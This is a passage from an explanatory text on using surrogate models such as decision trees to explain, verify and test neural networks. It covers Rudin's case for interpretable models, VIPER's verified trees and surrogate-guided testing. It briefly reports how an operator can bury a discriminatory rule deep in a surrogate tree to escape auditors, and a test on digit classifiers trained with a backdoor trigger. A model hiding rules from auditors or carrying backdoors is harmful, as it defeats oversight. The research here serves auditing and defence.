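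A coverage score describes the test suite. The four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) have full neuron coverage, meaning each hidden neuron was active on at least one of them. This puts no limit on how many failures remain. A random sample can limit the failure rate without measuring activations. If 300 inputs drawn at random from those the network will receive in use produce no failures, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound depends on random sampling, so a tester who picked the inputs for their activations can't claim it.

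A rule read from a surrogate describes the surrogate and may not hold for the network. The 96% tree flags an input only if x1 and x2 both exceed 0.8, so an owner might conclude that the alarm stays silent when one sign is at 0.7. But on the input (0.95, 0.7), the network computes 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.05 and raises a flag. The four-test suite wouldn't reveal this error because the network flags none of its inputs. The tree agrees with the network on all four tests, as does a tree that never flags anything, so both would have 100% fidelity on this suite.

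An operator can also hide an unwelcome rule. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) studied a decision system that never gives a positive decision to members of one group. Although they had expected a surrogate tree to split on group membership near the top, they showed that the operator can push that split arbitrarily far down, where an auditor is less likely to notice it.

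### When a rule carries over to the network

An engineer can sometimes prove that part of a surrogate also holds for the network. The tree raises a flag when x1 and x2 both exceed 0.8. Their sum then exceeds 1.6, which is enough for the network to raise a flag too. The tree's flags are therefore reliable, but the network can also raise a flag when the tree doesn't.

For numerical outputs, the engineer can look for the largest possible gap between the network f and the surrogate g:

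e = max over all inputs x of |f(x) − g(x)|

*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) uses optimisation to bound a surrogate's worst-case error. In that paper, the neural network is itself the surrogate, and it approximates a set of equations for an electricity grid.

The best linear fit to the example network's output score was 0.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2 − 0.85, and its largest error anywhere on the square is 0.25. The network's score must therefore be below zero whenever the linear score is below −0.25. This proves that the network stays silent if x1 + x2 is below 1.2, which covers 68% of the square. A fidelity score can't prove this because it is an average.

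Finding this maximum is easy for two neurons but hard for a large network. For models that read sequences, checking whether a network and an automaton are equivalent is generally intractable, according to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which applies automaton extraction to transformers.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

If the owners use a surrogate only to explain the network, the network still makes the decisions, so a proof about the surrogate doesn't restrict what the system does. If they install the 96% tree as the alarm instead, the alarm sounds only if both signs exceed 0.8. But the tree misses 68% of the inputs that the owners want flagged, while the network misses 36%.

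A developer who plans to replace a network also has to choose whether to train the replacement on the network's outputs or on the correct labels. In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, the linear surrogate would have been a worse replacement than the linear model trained directly on the true costs. But TREPAN's trees, which imitated a network, were more accurate than trees trained on the correct labels.

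### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She counts models too complicated for anyone to understand and models their owners keep secret as black boxes.

She argues first that explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90% of the time, users can't rely on it because a tenth of the explanations are incorrect.

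Two models can also agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

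People might accept these problems if interpretable models were much less accurate. Rudin denies that they usually are, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results led to larger gains, because her team could find and correct errors in the data. In criminal justice, she gives a complete model that predicts an arrest within two years if a person

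- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

On data from one Florida county, this model had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of the answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake.

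Vidal and Ferry give a more general reason to expect simple alternatives. Often, many models predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. A developer can then choose a readable model without losing much accuracy.

Rudin answers several objections to interpretable models. One is that companies need secrecy to make a profit. She sees no solution except policy, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a public model. Another is that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. She replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score has also become more creditworthy. She accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, but thinks a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high. A further objection is that black boxes find hidden patterns.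 She answers that a skilled analyst can often build an interpretable model that finds the same ones.

Her argument needs qualifying. ReLU networks do have exact explanations in the form of equivalent trees, but nobody can read the trees for large networks, so her first claim holds for explanations that people can use. Users can also run both models on a particular case to check whether the outputs agree, but this doesn't show whether the models produced them for the same reasons.

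COMPAS is also weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin notes that experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore supports disclosure more than replacing networks. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her example applications don't include systems that write text.

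Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer has to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. The prediction is plausible, partly because the proof is nearly impossible. Failing to find a good interpretable model doesn't show that there isn't one, so this version could block a black box that really is better. Rudin's weaker proposal, which requires organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, avoids this problem.

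A readable model still needs to be checked against what its owners wanted. For example, a reader could understand the rule "flag if x1 + x2 is above 1.6" without noticing that the owners wanted a threshold of 1.5.

### Proofs about VIPER's trees

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built replacements for networks that control games and simulated robots. Their algorithm, VIPER, turns the network's policy, meaning its choice of action in each state, into a decision tree:

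1. Run the network and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the training data.
3. Resample the data so that states where a wrong action is costly appear more often.
4. Fit a tree, run it to collect new states, and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the best tree.

Running the tree in step 4 matters because its mistakes can lead to states that the network would never reach. The weight in step 3 is

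weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first. If the worst action costs 100 points in one state and 1 point in another, the first state gets 100 times the weight. On the video game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while an older method without these weights needed 7,967.

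| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward: network → tree | What they proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 → 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 → 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 → 21 | How much the state can change without changing the action, at five states |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,189 → 4,014 | No proof reported |

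The trees matched the networks on the three tasks with proofs and lost about 4% of the reward on the fourth. The proofs depend on assumptions about the environment. The toy Pong proof assumes that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves vertically at or above a minimum speed. The cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the physics and covers only ten steps.

The toy Pong result shows why replacing a network needs care. The tree had played perfectly, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama fixed this by adding a node with a safer action to the tree or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

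The original network didn't have this failure, so the imitation introduced it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama add that they can't tell whether the network has other failures. The proof therefore helps only someone who deploys the tree.

They also tried to prove that a controller would bring the pole and cart back to rest. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it had this property. They proved it for another tree, trained on a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion, so the proof doesn't verify anything the network had learned.

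Trees were much faster to check than networks. Checking the tree took under 3 seconds for each of the five Atari states. A verifier for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The network it checked was not the one the tree imitated, so the comparison is only rough.

A tree that a solver can check may still be unreadable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree unaided. This surely applies to the 9,757-node half-cheetah tree. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to tasks with several agents.

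### Replacing part of the system

A surrogate can also restrict the network without replacing it. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, simulate many possible futures from the current state and group them into a tree of the actions the network would take. A person can inspect this tree before approving a plan, such as one for distributing vaccines among cities. The network then picks each action, but only from those the tree allows at that point.

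Whoever approved the tree knows which sequences of actions the system can take until it reaches the end of a branch and builds a new tree, but has no guarantee about the consequences of those actions. If the simulations left out a situation, the tree may also exclude the action the network would have chosen in it.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, replaces some attention heads of a language model the size of GPT-2 with short readable programs. The resulting circuit decides whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. Somani proves that it decides correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. On these prompts, the decision also stays the same if every number in the model's final internal state changes by up to 0.01. Running all the prompts could establish the first result, but not the second, because there are infinitely many such changes.

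Somani stresses that the proofs concern a rebuilt model, not the original, and makes no claim about other prompts. In his smaller experiments, when he installed a readable program and retrained the model to restore its performance, the model learned to produce the right answer without using the program. In the larger model, he therefore froze everything outside the programs so that retraining couldn't create a way around them. Size was also a problem, because for a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that matched exactly kept all 144 attention heads.

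### Searching for disagreements

If the network still makes the decisions, an engineer can check the surrogate against it by searching for inputs on which they disagree. DeepXplore does this with several networks. The same method should work with a network and a tree, though this is an extrapolation from DeepXplore's results. The tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient cannot guide the search. The engineer can instead search one leaf at a time for an input on which the network's output differs from the tree's.

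In the leaf where x1 exceeds 0.8 and x2 doesn't, the 96% tree never flags an input. The network's score rises with both inputs and reaches 0.2 at (1, 0.8), so a search that increases the score soon finds points where the network and tree disagree, such as (0.95, 0.7). The engineer should add this point to the surrogate's training data and to the four-test suite. It would be the first test in the suite to raise a flag, although neuron coverage would stay at 100%.

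But this search can't find the network's own fault. On the faulty strip, where x1 + x2 is between 1.5 and 1.6, neither model raises a flag. They disagree only on inputs that the network handles correctly. A disagreement reveals a fault in the network only if the surrogate is right where the network is wrong.

A surrogate can expose a network's errors when the intended rule is simple and the surrogate comes close to it, as when automaton extraction exposed misclassified sequences in recurrent networks. The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* avoids random sampling, which can be slow when the surrogate is nearly right. Its search can still become impractical, since some automata grew to more than 30,000 states.

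### Choosing tests from a surrogate

A surrogate's rules can suggest where to test even when it agrees with the network. The 96% tree changes its answer at the corner (0.8, 0.8), so a tester might try one input on each side. The network correctly flags (0.81, 0.81) but doesn't flag (0.79, 0.79), where x1 + x2 is 1.58, and this exposes the fault. This is only an illustration, but published methods use surrogates similarly and add a requirement for the solver to check.

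Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether raising certain inputs could wrongly lower a model's output, as when a higher income leads to a smaller loan. They fitted a decision tree to the model and used a solver to find violations in the tree. They then ran the inputs that produced them on the model itself, kept the confirmed violations and added the others to the tree's training data.

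The same procedure works on the example network, with the requirement that the network flag every input with x1 + x2 above 1.5. The 96% tree violates this requirement on 8.5% of the square, including the whole strip where the network fails. An input picked uniformly at random from the tree's violations therefore has a 53% chance of exposing a real failure, compared with 4.5% for one picked from the whole square. The input (0.95, 0.7) is a false alarm because the network flags it and the tree doesn't.

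Sharma and Wehrheim compared their method with two others on 90 models. Ten were neural networks, and the rest came from eight other learning algorithms:

| Method | Models with a confirmed violation (of 90) | Neural networks with a confirmed violation (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests chosen from a surrogate tree | 68 | 8 |
| Random tests spread widely over the inputs | 58 | 6 |
| Standard property-based testing | 42 | 4 |

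In nine models, the other methods found violations that the surrogate method missed. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim think the trees approximated these models poorly. The surrogate method can also stop early. For seven models, the first tree already met the monotonicity requirement, so the solver produced no candidate violations. This proves that the tree is monotone, but the model may not be.

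Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, extend the method to other requirements and allow a small neural network as the surrogate. In one experiment, they trained digit recognisers on data containing a trigger, a few pixels meant to make the network output a digit chosen by the attacker. They then looked for images that contained the trigger but didn't make the network output that digit. With a tree as the surrogate, they found such an image in only 4 of 32 settings, and in at most 20% of the runs in each of those 4. With a small neural network as the surrogate, they found one in every run of all 32 settings.

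The surrogate that worked was small enough for a solver to analyse, but people could not read it, so a surrogate can be useful for testing without explaining anything. The size of the network under test matters less here, because the solver analyses only the surrogate. The number of inputs limits the method more. Sharma and colleagues reduced the digits to 10 by 10 pixels and expect images with thousands of pixels to be difficult for the solver.
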